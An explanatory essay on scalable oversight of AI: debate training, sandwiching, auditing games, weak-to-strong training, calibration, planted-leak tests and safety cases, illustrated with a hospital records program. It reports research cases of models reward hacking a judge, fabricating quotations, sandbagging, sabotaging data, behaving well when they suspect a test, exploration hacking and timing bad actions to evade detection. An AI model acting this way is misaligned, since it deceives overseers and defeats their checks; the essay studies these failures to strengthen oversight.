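Debate is meant as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments only ask models to debate once. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate for training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the remaining share. The researchers did not use the correct answers for training, only to monitor it.

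When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to fool the judge, and her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She inserted comments that imitated the judge or an approving critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about 90 per cent of her solutions contained them. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts kept matching the truth about as well as before, and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. It peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because on real work without an answer key, a developer would not know when to stop training Alice before she got worse.

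But Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques until he won almost every time, whether or not he was right. A limit of up to 150 words restored the balance but kept him from explaining subtle errors properly. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the damage. Using software to mark genuine quotations, as in Michael's experiment, would have been a very easy way to stop this particular trick.

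The LessWrong post *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems with a smaller judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, sometimes after first agreeing with it. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving. This can happen when the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 20 per cent of correct solutions and 5 per cent of wrong ones, Alice is still four times as likely to win with a correct solution. Such a judge can be useful in training, but a hospital could not rely on it to approve programs because it would reject four out of five correct ones.

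It is also unclear how much the critic's training contributes. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* imitates training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting those that do best with the judge. In the main experiments, on 28 problems, adding a critic generally made the selected solutions more accurate, but selecting the best critiques instead of average ones made essentially no difference. By contrast, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that a critic that did not train alongside Alice helped little or not at all. Selecting from a fixed pool cannot produce a trick that the model would almost never try unprompted, so actual training may need a critic that keeps learning.

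### Does debate reward the better persuader?

Debate trains AI systems to convince a judge, and they are already very good at convincing people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If persuasive skill works equally well for false claims, debate might train systems to deceive.

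The donation result, however, shows how far a canvasser can move a listener when no one argues back, while the outcome of a debate depends on the difference between two speakers. Suppose the argument for the right answer adds 2 to the judge's log-odds and the argument for the wrong answer subtracts 1. The judge then picks the right answer 73 per cent of the time. If training adds the same amount to both arguments, accuracy stays the same. If it doubles the force of both, accuracy rises to 88 per cent. But if training helps the false side more, and the figures become 2.5 and 3, accuracy falls to 38 per cent. In consultancy no opposing argument offsets the consultant's, so any increase in a dishonest consultant's skill makes the judge less accurate.

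In Khan's and Arnesen's experiments, and in the benchmark, persuasive skill helped the true side more. Michael's figures suggest the same, since accuracy was higher in debate and lower in consultancy when skilled people argued instead of GPT-4. Skill at finding and presenting evidence favours the side with more evidence, and in most of these tasks the honest debater had something definite to point to, such as a passage in a story or a line of arithmetic.

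Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied another kind of skill. They wrote AI debates about four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Some versions repeated an early impression, and others used fallacies, jargon or greater length. Both sides had the same facts. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. If the true side would otherwise win 60 per cent of the time, this shift would lower its ratio of wins to losses from 1.5 to about 1.1 when the false side used the rewritten speeches, and raise it to 2.2 when the true side did.

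The researchers had kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. They also report that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the difference may exist only because the first two stories were easier.

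Both debaters would have a reason to learn these tricks, and the effects might then cancel, but the judge would still pay less attention to the evidence. Judges in Liu's study who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the others. This may be because more careful people noticed the evidence more, but asking judges to check it before they vote would take little effort. On present evidence, persuasion seems to help judges reach the truth when the honest side can show them something they can check, and there is much less reason to expect this when it cannot. In an argument over whether the hospital's clearances are sensible, the honest side would mostly have nothing checkable to show.

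### Structured conflict in human groups

Organisations had to choose between conflict and agreement long before anyone proposed that choice for AI. Mason's planning case, in which executives tested two opposed plans against the same figures, had no comparison group. Later researchers added one. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three procedures in a laboratory. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group proposes a plan and the rest build a counter-plan on opposite assumptions. In devil's advocacy, the rest only criticise the plan. In the consensus procedure, everyone discusses the problem until they agree.

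Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy, which supports Mason's main claim for it. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to keep working together and to accept the decision. Schwenk's *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), which combined the results of such experiments, found that devil's advocacy was more effective than following an expert's recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker.

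The two procedures resemble the two main forms of AI debate. Debaters who defend rival answers are close to dialectical inquiry, and a critic who attacks one solution is a devil's advocate. The finding that criticism alone accounts for much of the benefit agrees with Elasky's result that one critique was enough. The comparison is limited because a business plan has no answer key. Raters scored the recommendations for quality, so the experiments show that conflict produced plans that looked better to informed people, but scalable oversight cannot assume that what looks better to them is better. The members of each group were also roughly equals who wanted a good decision, whereas a hospital's reviewers face debaters that know more than they do and are trained only to win.

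Adversarial debate can harm a team, but this may matter less for AI because the two models the hospital sets against each other do not have to work together afterward. The hospital would still have to persuade the staff on the losing side of the argument to use the program.

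## Testing oversight against answers that are known but withheld

The researchers who ran the debate experiments knew the right answers and withheld them from the judges, so they could tell which procedures helped. A supervisor can do the same outside the laboratory. Before relying on reviewers for work that nobody can check, the supervisor tests them on work with known answers, records how often they are right, and keeps making the tests harder. This practice comes closer to Singerian inquiry than any other current oversight practice.

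### What to do when all the readings agree

Churchman explains Singer's view of measurement with a bag of sugar. A customer buys five pounds, weighs the bag at home and gets four and a half. The grocer's scale still shows five. The two of them can take the bag to a druggist, who has a finer balance, checks it constantly against standard weights and has no stake in the quarrel. If the grocer still objects, they can go to the National Bureau of Standards. A standard, in this sense, is a set of operations that would in principle settle any such disagreement. The appeals end at the Bureau because the community has agreed to end them there, so the design is Lockean so far.

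Singer disagrees with Locke about what to do when the readings agree. Suppose someone measures an object several times with a rod. If only the object or only the rod changes length between readings, the readings will differ and reveal a problem. But if both are made of the same temperature-sensitive material, they will expand and contract together, and the readings will agree as if nothing had changed. More readings of the same kind cannot show whether the lengths changed. An AI judge trained on the same text as the model it judges is like a rod made of the same material as the object.

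Singer's rule is therefore that when all readings are identical, the inquirer must measure more finely until they differ. Consensus labelling would stop once the readings agreed. If nine reviewers all called the records program safe, a Lockean hospital would accept that answer, but a Singerian one would suspect that "safe or unsafe" was too coarse a question. It could ask each reviewer to list every place the program copies a patient's record to, and the nine lists would almost certainly differ.

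When readings differ, the inquirer can revise the hypothesis, change how it corrects the readings, or tolerate the inconsistency until more evidence arrives. Correcting the readings often requires a variable from another science, which Singer called "sweeping in". The astronomer Bessel, for instance, accounted for discrepancies by allowing for the observers' reaction times. But refining a measurement proves nothing by itself, and Churchman jokes about estimating the population of angels to within one or two. In AI oversight, known answers provide a check that is missing when the overseer only asks finer questions.

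### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to practise oversight on existing systems. Researchers choose a task on which a model is "sandwiched" between two groups of people, potentially better than one but worse than the other. The less capable group then has to get the model to produce work as good as the more capable group's. Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, which had absorbed a vast amount of medical text but tended to write like a random internet user.

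A commenter on the post asked for the experts to be completely absent from the training, and Cotra endorsed this as a major goal. Another exchange gives a reason not to expect quick success. A business owner who doesn't know the law must rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants the contract to achieve. People have faced this problem for centuries, yet an owner who knows contract law will probably still get a better contract than one who doesn't.

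*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this type. People answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from an AI assistant they knew was unreliable, and a separate 100 without it. One group answered specialist exam questions, while the other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each.

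| | **Exam questions** | **Stories** |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. They did so by asking about each option separately, restarting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself, and requesting quotations they could look up in the story.

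The withheld answers also showed that the group was overconfident. On 84 of the exam questions, the combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but it was right on only 81 per cent of them. At that confidence, about one of the 84 answers should have been wrong, but about 16 were. Further discussion among the four, however long, might not have exposed this.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in some respects. It used existing answer keys instead of experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question. This feedback seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves. But because of it, they did not have to do the hardest part of the job, which is deciding without feedback that a method has become reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five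 people in each group because that person had beaten the model unaided.

The longer-term plan is to train judges on many subjects where somebody can check the answers, then use those judges on subjects where nobody can. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, called it a big open question whether their skill would carry over. He also worried that people may have blind spots that no amount of feedback removes. Researchers can measure such a blind spot only if it appears in the practice subjects.

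### Auditing games

Sandwiching tests whether supervisors can get good work out of a model, while auditing games test whether they can find out what is wrong with it. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, a second team looks for it without knowing what it is, and the first team then reveals the answer.

In a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, the model had learned to exploit known weaknesses of reward models and to hide this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), their success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. A hospital that buys an AI-written program would normally lack that access too.

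Later games gave very different results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the flaw was sandbagging, or hiding one's abilities during a test. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared two models that underperformed on purpose and three harmless ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They flagged one sandbagger but cleared the other, and they wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

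Training on a single correct worked example from the same test did bring every sandbagging model up to its full performance. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method may still be good enough for a supervisor who only wants to know what a model can do.

Anthropic's auditors did much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor who had two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly.

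The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but in its overall report and average scores, thousands of merely odd conversations obscured these few cases. The auditor found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. The hospital should do the same, because a single leak would make its claim false even if the average score were good.

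The two games are hard to compare because Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to hide, while Taylor and colleagues let the first team do everything it could to mislead the auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) varied the difficulty systematically. They planted 14 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in 56 versions of one model. An AI agent then questioned each version and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

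Using ordinary conversation alone, the agent had a correct answer among its ten guesses in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. But success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had relatively weak training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On this harder group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

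An auditor's success rate therefore depends on both the auditor and the planted flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that nobody knows which kind of planted flaw best resembles those that future models will develop on their own. They also suspect that planted flaws may be easier to find, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves readable traces in the model.

### Following the trend as the gap widens

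Known answers can also show how quickly oversight gets worse as the supervised model improves. Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues studied in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), is one way to look at this. A developer trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one, in the hope that it will learn the task without copying all the mistakes. The withheld answers then show how much of the strong model's ability survived:

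share of the gap recovered = (accuracy with weak labels − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − supervisor's accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, and the strong model reaches 78 per cent when it learns from the supervisor and 90 per cent when it learns from true labels. Learning from the supervisor has recovered 18 of the 30 points, or 60 per cent of the gap. A model that copied the supervisor perfectly, errors included, would recover none. As in the training on majority votes, scattered errors probably do less harm than consistent ones, because a strong model can learn to predict a consistent error. The formula needs true labels, so it cannot be applied to work where only weak supervision is available.

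*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* instead fits a curve to the results of many contests and extends it. It borrows the Elo ratings of chess, in which the overseer's chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_overseen − E_overseer) / 400))

If the overseen system's rating in a game is 400 points above the overseer's, the overseer succeeds one time in eleven. Skill in a game does not necessarily rise at the same rate as general ability, so for each game the study fits a line relating the two. The line is flat at both ends, where players are too weak to take part or too strong to improve further. The table gives the estimated success rates when the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability.

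| **Game** | **Overseer's task** | **Success** |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | identify one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | notice a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would succeed half the time, while a random player would almost never succeed in the other games.

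These estimates already allow the overseer to work through intermediaries. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each check is easier than a single check across the whole gap, but all of them have to succeed. If five checks each succeed 90 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds 59 per cent of the time. Errors that carry over from one check to the next could make the real figure higher or lower.

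The code game is closest to the hospital's problem. Stronger models won it more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked as intended. Among the flaws that worked, those from stronger models were no better hidden. Many were obvious to people, and all were in short programs. The curve is also based on models from 2025 and earlier, so applying it to today's systems means extending it well beyond the data. It already has flat stretches, so the trend may not continue in a straight line.

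### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a hospital uses an AI reviewer that gives each program a risk score, and must decide which scores are low enough to approve. The hospital has 99 programs that it knows to be leaky and that the reviewer has never seen. It ranks them by score and approves only programs that score below the fifth-lowest, so four of the 99 would pass. If the next leaky program comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of passing.

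This is the basic idea of conformal calibration. The hospital doesn't need to understand how the reviewer works, but future programs must resemble the 99. If a new AI system made different mistakes, the guarantee would fail without warning.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid this assumption by adjusting the degree of caution during use, instead of fixing it on held-out cases. After each decision,

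λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α)

where λ is the level of caution, ℓ is 1 if the decision caused harm and 0 if it did not, α is the tolerated rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 5 per cent, one harmful decision raises caution as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. In the long run, the rate of harm stays at or below α even if the cases change unpredictably, provided that enough caution would prevent the harm.

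The rule counts only harm that somebody notices. If the hospital discovers half of its leaks, the rate it observes will settle at 5 per cent or less, while the true rate may be 10 per cent. Churchman makes a similar objection to John Dewey's view that a measurement is sound if using it "works out satisfactorily". Most American drivers might have said that their engines worked out satisfactorily until they learned about air pollution.

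### Forty planted leaks

The hospital can test its reviewers without waiting for harm. Its security team plants 40 leaks in a copy of the records program and gives the copy to the reviewers as if it were the original. The reviewers report 51 leaks, of which 34 are planted and 17 are real, so they have found 85 per cent of the planted leaks. If they find real leaks at the same rate, the program has 17 / 0.85 = 20 real leaks, and they have missed three.

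Singer would have reported this result with its uncertainty. Instead of "X is P", he suggested saying that an object "is to be taken as having property P plus or minus E". With only forty trials, the reviewers' true rate could plausibly lie between 71 and 93 per cent. The program is therefore to be taken as having 20 leaks, plus four or minus two. The range would be wider if it also allowed for luck in which real leaks the reviewers found.

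The test also shows how much evidence a clean review provides. Suppose the reviewers had found 34 planted leaks and no real ones. They would miss a single real leak 15 per cent of the time, so if they raise no false alarms, the ratio is 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7. It was 1.1 for reviewers who read a random tenth of the code.

All of this assumes that real leaks are as easy to find as planted ones, and the figures give no way to test this. Suppose the program contains 18 ordinary leaks, which reviewers find 85 per cent of the time, and 17 well-hidden ones, which they find 10 per cent of the time. On average, they would find 15.3 ordinary leaks and 1.7 well-hidden ones, which again makes 17. The same review result is therefore consistent with either three or 18 unfound leaks.

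We have good reason to fear the second case. The AI system has presumably tested its own program and removed the leaks it could recognise, while the security team can plant only leaks it can think of. If nobody on the team has heard of the problem with stored copies, none of the 40 planted leaks will be of that kind.

Following Singer's rule, the hospital should break the 85 per cent down by location. Suppose the reviewers found all 20 of the leaks planted in queries, 13 of 15 in logs and one of five in stored copies. If they also found 12 real leaks in queries, four in logs and one in stored copies, the estimated total rises to about 22, and four of the roughly five still unfound are in stored copies. The last figure is very rough, because it depends on five planted leaks and one real one, but the hospital can use it to decide where to look next.

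A second team of reviewers can provide a check using only real leaks. If it finds 12, and ten of them are among the first team's 17, then the first team has found ten-twelfths of the second team's leaks, which suggests a total of about 17 × 12 / 10 = 20. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method fails if the teams share blind spots. If all 12 of the second team's leaks were already on the first team's list, the estimate would be 17, with none left to find. Two teams that had learned from the same manual could easily produce that result even if both had missed the same leaks.

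The security team should plant leaks of as many origins as possible, including ones that other hospitals found only after years of use. The team also has to keep an exact list of them and work on a copy, since a forgotten planted leak is as dangerous as a real one.

### Answer keys with mistakes in them

Sandwiching depends on people who know more than the model, and there are fewer of them every year. In 2023, Bowman described a set of science questions so specialised that scientists from other fields did poorly even after searching the web for half an hour or more. GPT-4 with web search answered 39 per cent correctly. Once models overtake the specialists who write such questions, nobody will be able to serve as the expert in sandwiching.

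Test sets also contain mistakes. When Bowman and colleagues first tried their exam questions on people, they found recurring formatting errors, and the maintainers of the question set corrected the most systematic ones. Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 30 questions in 1,000 and a model is wrong on ten others. The two will disagree on 40 questions, and the key will be wrong on three-quarters of those. An examiner who trusts the key will score the model at 96 per cent instead of 99, and a developer who trains on it will teach the model the key's mistakes.

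A Singerian inquirer should correct the key, but correcting it only where the model disagrees introduces a bias. If the model and the key share a mistake, nobody rechecks the answer, and it counts as correct. The examiner should therefore also recheck a random sample of the answers that matched. An examiner can redo a disputed calculation, but the hospital would have much more trouble deciding whether the program or the key was wrong about a disputed clearance.

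Researchers can delay the shortage of experts by restricting the supervisors, as Bowman and colleagues did with their five-minute limit. Planting flaws delays it further, because whoever plants a flaw knows where it is without having to be better than the model at finding it. But that person must still be able to invent flaws as subtle as the model's own.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside it. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work showing that leading models can recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently.

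Suppose a model cuts corners on 10 per cent of real jobs but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests in five. Testers will then see it cut corners on 2 per cent of tests. Repeating the tests will make that estimate more precise, but it will stay near 2 per cent. The problem resembles Churchman's example of a measuring rod and an object that expand together, except that here testing changes the model's behaviour.

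One of Treutlein's saboteurs reasoned this way. When someone pressed it to release a model without authorisation, it refused, after writing in its reasoning that the request might be a test and that refusing might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. The auditor could still identify it because its written reasoning mentioned the hidden goal, but a model that kept such thoughts out of its reasoning would have looked loyal in that conversation. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any of their saboteurs to recognise tests and behave well in them, and they list this as future work. Cotra also acknowledged that sandwiching was not designed to expose a model that behaves well only until its training ends.

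The hospital is better placed than a laboratory to run these tests because it can hide them in ordinary work. When reviewers, whether people or AI models, receive the real program with planted leaks, they have fewer clues that it is a test. However, planted leaks test only the reviewers, not how the system that wrote the program behaves when it has no sign that anyone is checking.

### When to stop, and who checks the checkers

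Singerian inquiry has no natural end. In Churchman's account, authority is spread through the whole inquiring system, and "no component is the controller". If an inquirer can always correct its readings to save its theory, there is also no final authority to settle disputes. Churchman accepts this in order to avoid relying on a false authority. It is harder to accept for a hospital manager who has to approve or refuse the records program by Friday.

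Further rounds of review can partly check the estimate based on the planted leaks. If only three real leaks remain and reviewers find 85 per cent of leaks, a second round with fresh reviewers should find two or three, and a third round almost none. If 18 remain and most are well hidden, the second round should find about four and the third one or two more. Leaks that keep appearing after the predicted number has been found are evidence that the estimate was wrong. Even if reviewers stop finding leaks when predicted, the decision depends on the purpose. Three unfound leaks may be acceptable in a trial on invented patients but not in a psychiatric ward.

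The hospital should also ask whether its methods would have found a problem if there had been one. Anthropic had cited its pre-release audits as evidence that its current Claude models were unlikely to sabotage the company. The game with three saboteurs tested those audits. Treutlein and colleagues used a lighter version of the usual audit procedure, and the human auditor, Samuel Bowman, plays a similar role in the real audits.

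A series of audits that found no sabotage is evidence of loyalty only if the procedure clears loyal models more readily than saboteurs, though a Lockean inquirer might be satisfied with the clean audits alone. The auditor caught all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model, so a clean audit is some evidence against open sabotage. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage by a model that conceals its intentions, since the researchers trained none of the three saboteurs to do so.

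Unlike the druggist who weighed the sugar, Anthropic had a stake in the result, because it was testing its own procedure. Bowman also co-wrote the study, although he did not know which models were the saboteurs. The hospital can avoid this weakness by asking an outsider to plant the leaks. An outsider who has seen leaks at other hospitals may also plant kinds that the hospital's security team has never heard of.

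## Combining the methods and choosing among them

Planted leaks measure how well the hospital's reviewers search, but they don't show whether the clearances are sensible or whether a proof covers the backups. To approve the records program responsibly, the hospital needs several kinds of justification. Engineers in safety-critical industries combine these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

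### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), outlines such an argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. It focuses on the danger that the system sabotages the research, for instance by faking data. In the imagined set-up, one copy of the system answers the developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and sends back a paper. The developers then reset the data centre and use the paper only if it passes every one of several debates about whether it is true.

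The company trains the system through debate and continues this training while the system is in use. The argument for safety holds only if all four of its claims are true.

| **Claim** | **Intended support** | **Kind of justification** |
|---|---|---|
| The system has learned to debate about as well as it can | Proof that good players exist at a realistic cost; signs that training has levelled off; evidence that the system is not holding back | Proof and measurement |
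| A system that debates well gives few wrong answers | Proof that a short debate matches an exhaustive one; trials of human judges | Proof, conflict and agreement |
| Errors stay rare during use | Continued training on the system's daily work | Measurement |
| So few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Experts' analysis of possible attacks; a calculation | Agreement and proof |

These claims do not depend on fit across different models. Such fit becomes relevant only where Buhl and colleagues suggest adding separate arguments based on tests of the system's behaviour or studies of its internal workings.

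The link between good debating and correct answers is indirect, because nobody can check the answers directly. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every argument and counter-argument to its end and asks a judge about each. A theorem could show that a debate between strong players gives nearly the same result as this procedure, and prover-estimator debate has such a theorem for arguments that tolerate small errors. But no theorem shows that the exhaustive procedure finds the truth. It could miss truths that come from long experience and have no step-by-step argument, such as which research plan is promising. It could also accept a falsehood that has a convincing argument. A debater could use a term in different senses in different branches of the argument, and judges who see only the ends of branches would not notice.

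### The weakest link

Buhl and colleagues say a major gap is the lack of evidence that the system is not holding back. A system might hold back through exploration hacking, which means not trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. They list six ideas for ruling this out but do not yet know of a robust method. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back.

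Human judgement seems an even weaker part of the argument. Knowing that the system has tried everything the judges reward is useful only if they reward the right things. If the judges share a bias, a more thorough search will find more ways to exploit it. The sketch also has an AI model imitate the human judges, so errors can come from the people or from the imitation. Developers can measure both kinds of error in mathematics, where they know the answers, but the safety case is meant for questions where they do not. The argument is largely mathematical, but it depends on the Lockean premise that competent people will judge small questions correctly.

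A less obvious weakness in the claim about harm is that a system could concentrate its bad actions in a few runs. Suppose it takes 2,000 actions in each run, one in 1,000 is bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions. If the bad actions occurred at random, about one run in 20,000 would contain ten or more. But a system that chose when to misbehave could act perfectly in four runs, take ten bad actions in the fifth, and still average two per run. Continued training might not prevent this, because the remaining errors are the ones that debate fails to catch. To keep the chance of sabotage below one in 1,000 however the bad actions are distributed, the company would need an error rate of about one in 200,000. In its research agenda, UK AISI describes strategic control of the remaining errors as the worst case for safety.

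### Chains and layers

Combining justifications can make an argument stronger or weaker, depending on how they fit together. The four claims must all be true for the whole argument to hold. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the argument has only a 66 per cent chance of holding. Four layers of protection are more reliable than one because any one of them is enough. If each has a 10 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all four fail is 1 in 10,000.

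Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. The chain would then be one layer among several. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined whether such layers would be independent by comparing seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes. RLHF, its variant with AI judges, and weak-to-strong training shared almost all of their failure modes, so using all three would add little protection. Debate complemented them better. Failure can also come from outside the techniques, since a company in a hurry may drop several layers at once if safe systems cost more or perform worse.

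Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. They note that the techniques may be hard to combine, because RLHF and weak-to-strong training start with a model that already has most of its abilities, while debate assumes the model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process.

### What later work changed

In the experiments Buhl and colleagues could cite in 2025, debate helped judges who lacked information, but not judges who could see the whole problem. Results from 2026 on code, puzzles and mathematics are more encouraging for judges who can see the whole problem. These results fill part of the gap in the evidence, but they all come from fields with known correct answers.

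Other work has made the claim about harm harder to defend. Buhl and colleagues foresaw that the system might sabotage research with statements that mislead without being false, and they expected resetting the data centre to limit this. But the slant that Holland and colleagues analyse builds up within a single debate, so a reset between runs would not stop it.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed instance. This is reassuring about those models, but it relies on measurement alone and does not test the debate argument.

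*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for advanced AI, raises a more general objection. In established practice, engineers develop a safety case throughout a system's life and use it to find and reduce hazards. The critique finds that alignment safety cases tend instead to justify a system after its developers have built it. This is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which describes a system that did not yet exist and which UK AISI used to set its research priorities. But a company that writes its first safety case the week before a release will probably look for evidence that supports the release. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their own argument is not strong with current techniques.

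### A rule for matching methods to problems

The debate sketch makes different kinds of claims, so it needs different justifications. Mitroff and Turoff propose a rule for matching justifications to claims in their 1975 chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book. They wrote it for people who design expert panels.

| **Problem** | **Suitable inquiry** | **Risk** |
|---|---|---|
| Well-structured, and experts agree on what the problem is | Lockean | Agreement may stifle a debate that people need |
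| Well-structured, with a formal statement and solution | Leibnizian | The modeller has to take the assumptions on faith |
| Ill-structured, with several reasonable formulations | Kantian | Extra models waste time if one formulation is clearly right |
| "Wickedly" ill-structured, so that people dispute what the problem is | Hegelian | Conflict is a nuisance if the problem is clear |
| How to manage the other four | Singerian | The cost may be prohibitive |

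Mitroff and Turoff's examples of Kantian inquiry include a study of the place of people with intellectual disabilities in society. Teachers, parents and psychiatrists each understood part of the subject, so the organisers wanted to collect their views without asking them to agree on one. Mitroff and Turoff knew of no panel that had yet applied Singerian inquiry, but thought that the members of such a panel should help design it and ask how taking part had changed them.

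The rule is sensible, but somebody has to decide which kind of problem the hospital has. The software department may consider access to records a well-structured problem, while a patients' group disputes the whole question. So in practice, Singerian inquiry has to come first as well as last. Mitroff and Turoff support the rule with argument and a few cases, but did not compare it with any other way of choosing. They also assume competent participants. Cryptographers agreed on what it would mean to break HAWK, and the problem had an exact formal statement, yet experts missed the attack during two years of review. An overseer needs to know both how well-structured a problem is and whether anyone would ever discover a mistake.

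### Four questions for the rule

The rule is easy to apply to the records program's claim that "no query returns a record above the user's clearance." This claim has a formal statement, so the rule recommends proof. The claim that "no user can read a record outside their clearance" is broader because it also covers routes such as backups, which nobody has listed completely. For those routes, the rule recommends several models. The rule works well here if the hospital applies it to each part of the broader claim. If the hospital classified the whole claim as well-structured, it would get a valid proof that doesn't cover every route.

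Now suppose the hospital wants to forecast how often staff will use the emergency override next month. Mitroff and Turoff think consensus may suit forecasts of technology, but they prefer several models when the future depends on people's plans, as it does here. The hospital can test both methods by recording their forecasts, comparing them with the number of overrides at the end of each month, and keeping whichever method does better. Getting the outcome quickly matters more here than the structure of the problem, as it does for hurricane forecasts. Mitroff and Turoff's rule gives better guidance for a forecast ten years ahead. Different models can then show the hospital a range of possible futures, though there will be no record to show which model to trust.

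A research finding usually contains several problems. Suppose an AI system analyses 10,000 patients, half of whom took a drug, and reports that the drug cut readmissions from 26 to 14 per cent. Of the patients who took it, 4,000 had a mild form of the illness and 1,000 a severe form. Of those who didn't, 1,000 had the mild form and 4,000 the severe form. If 10 per cent of mild cases and 30 per cent of severe cases return to hospital, with or without the drug, the readmission rates will be exactly 14 per cent for those who took it and 26 per cent for those who didn't, even though the drug has no effect.

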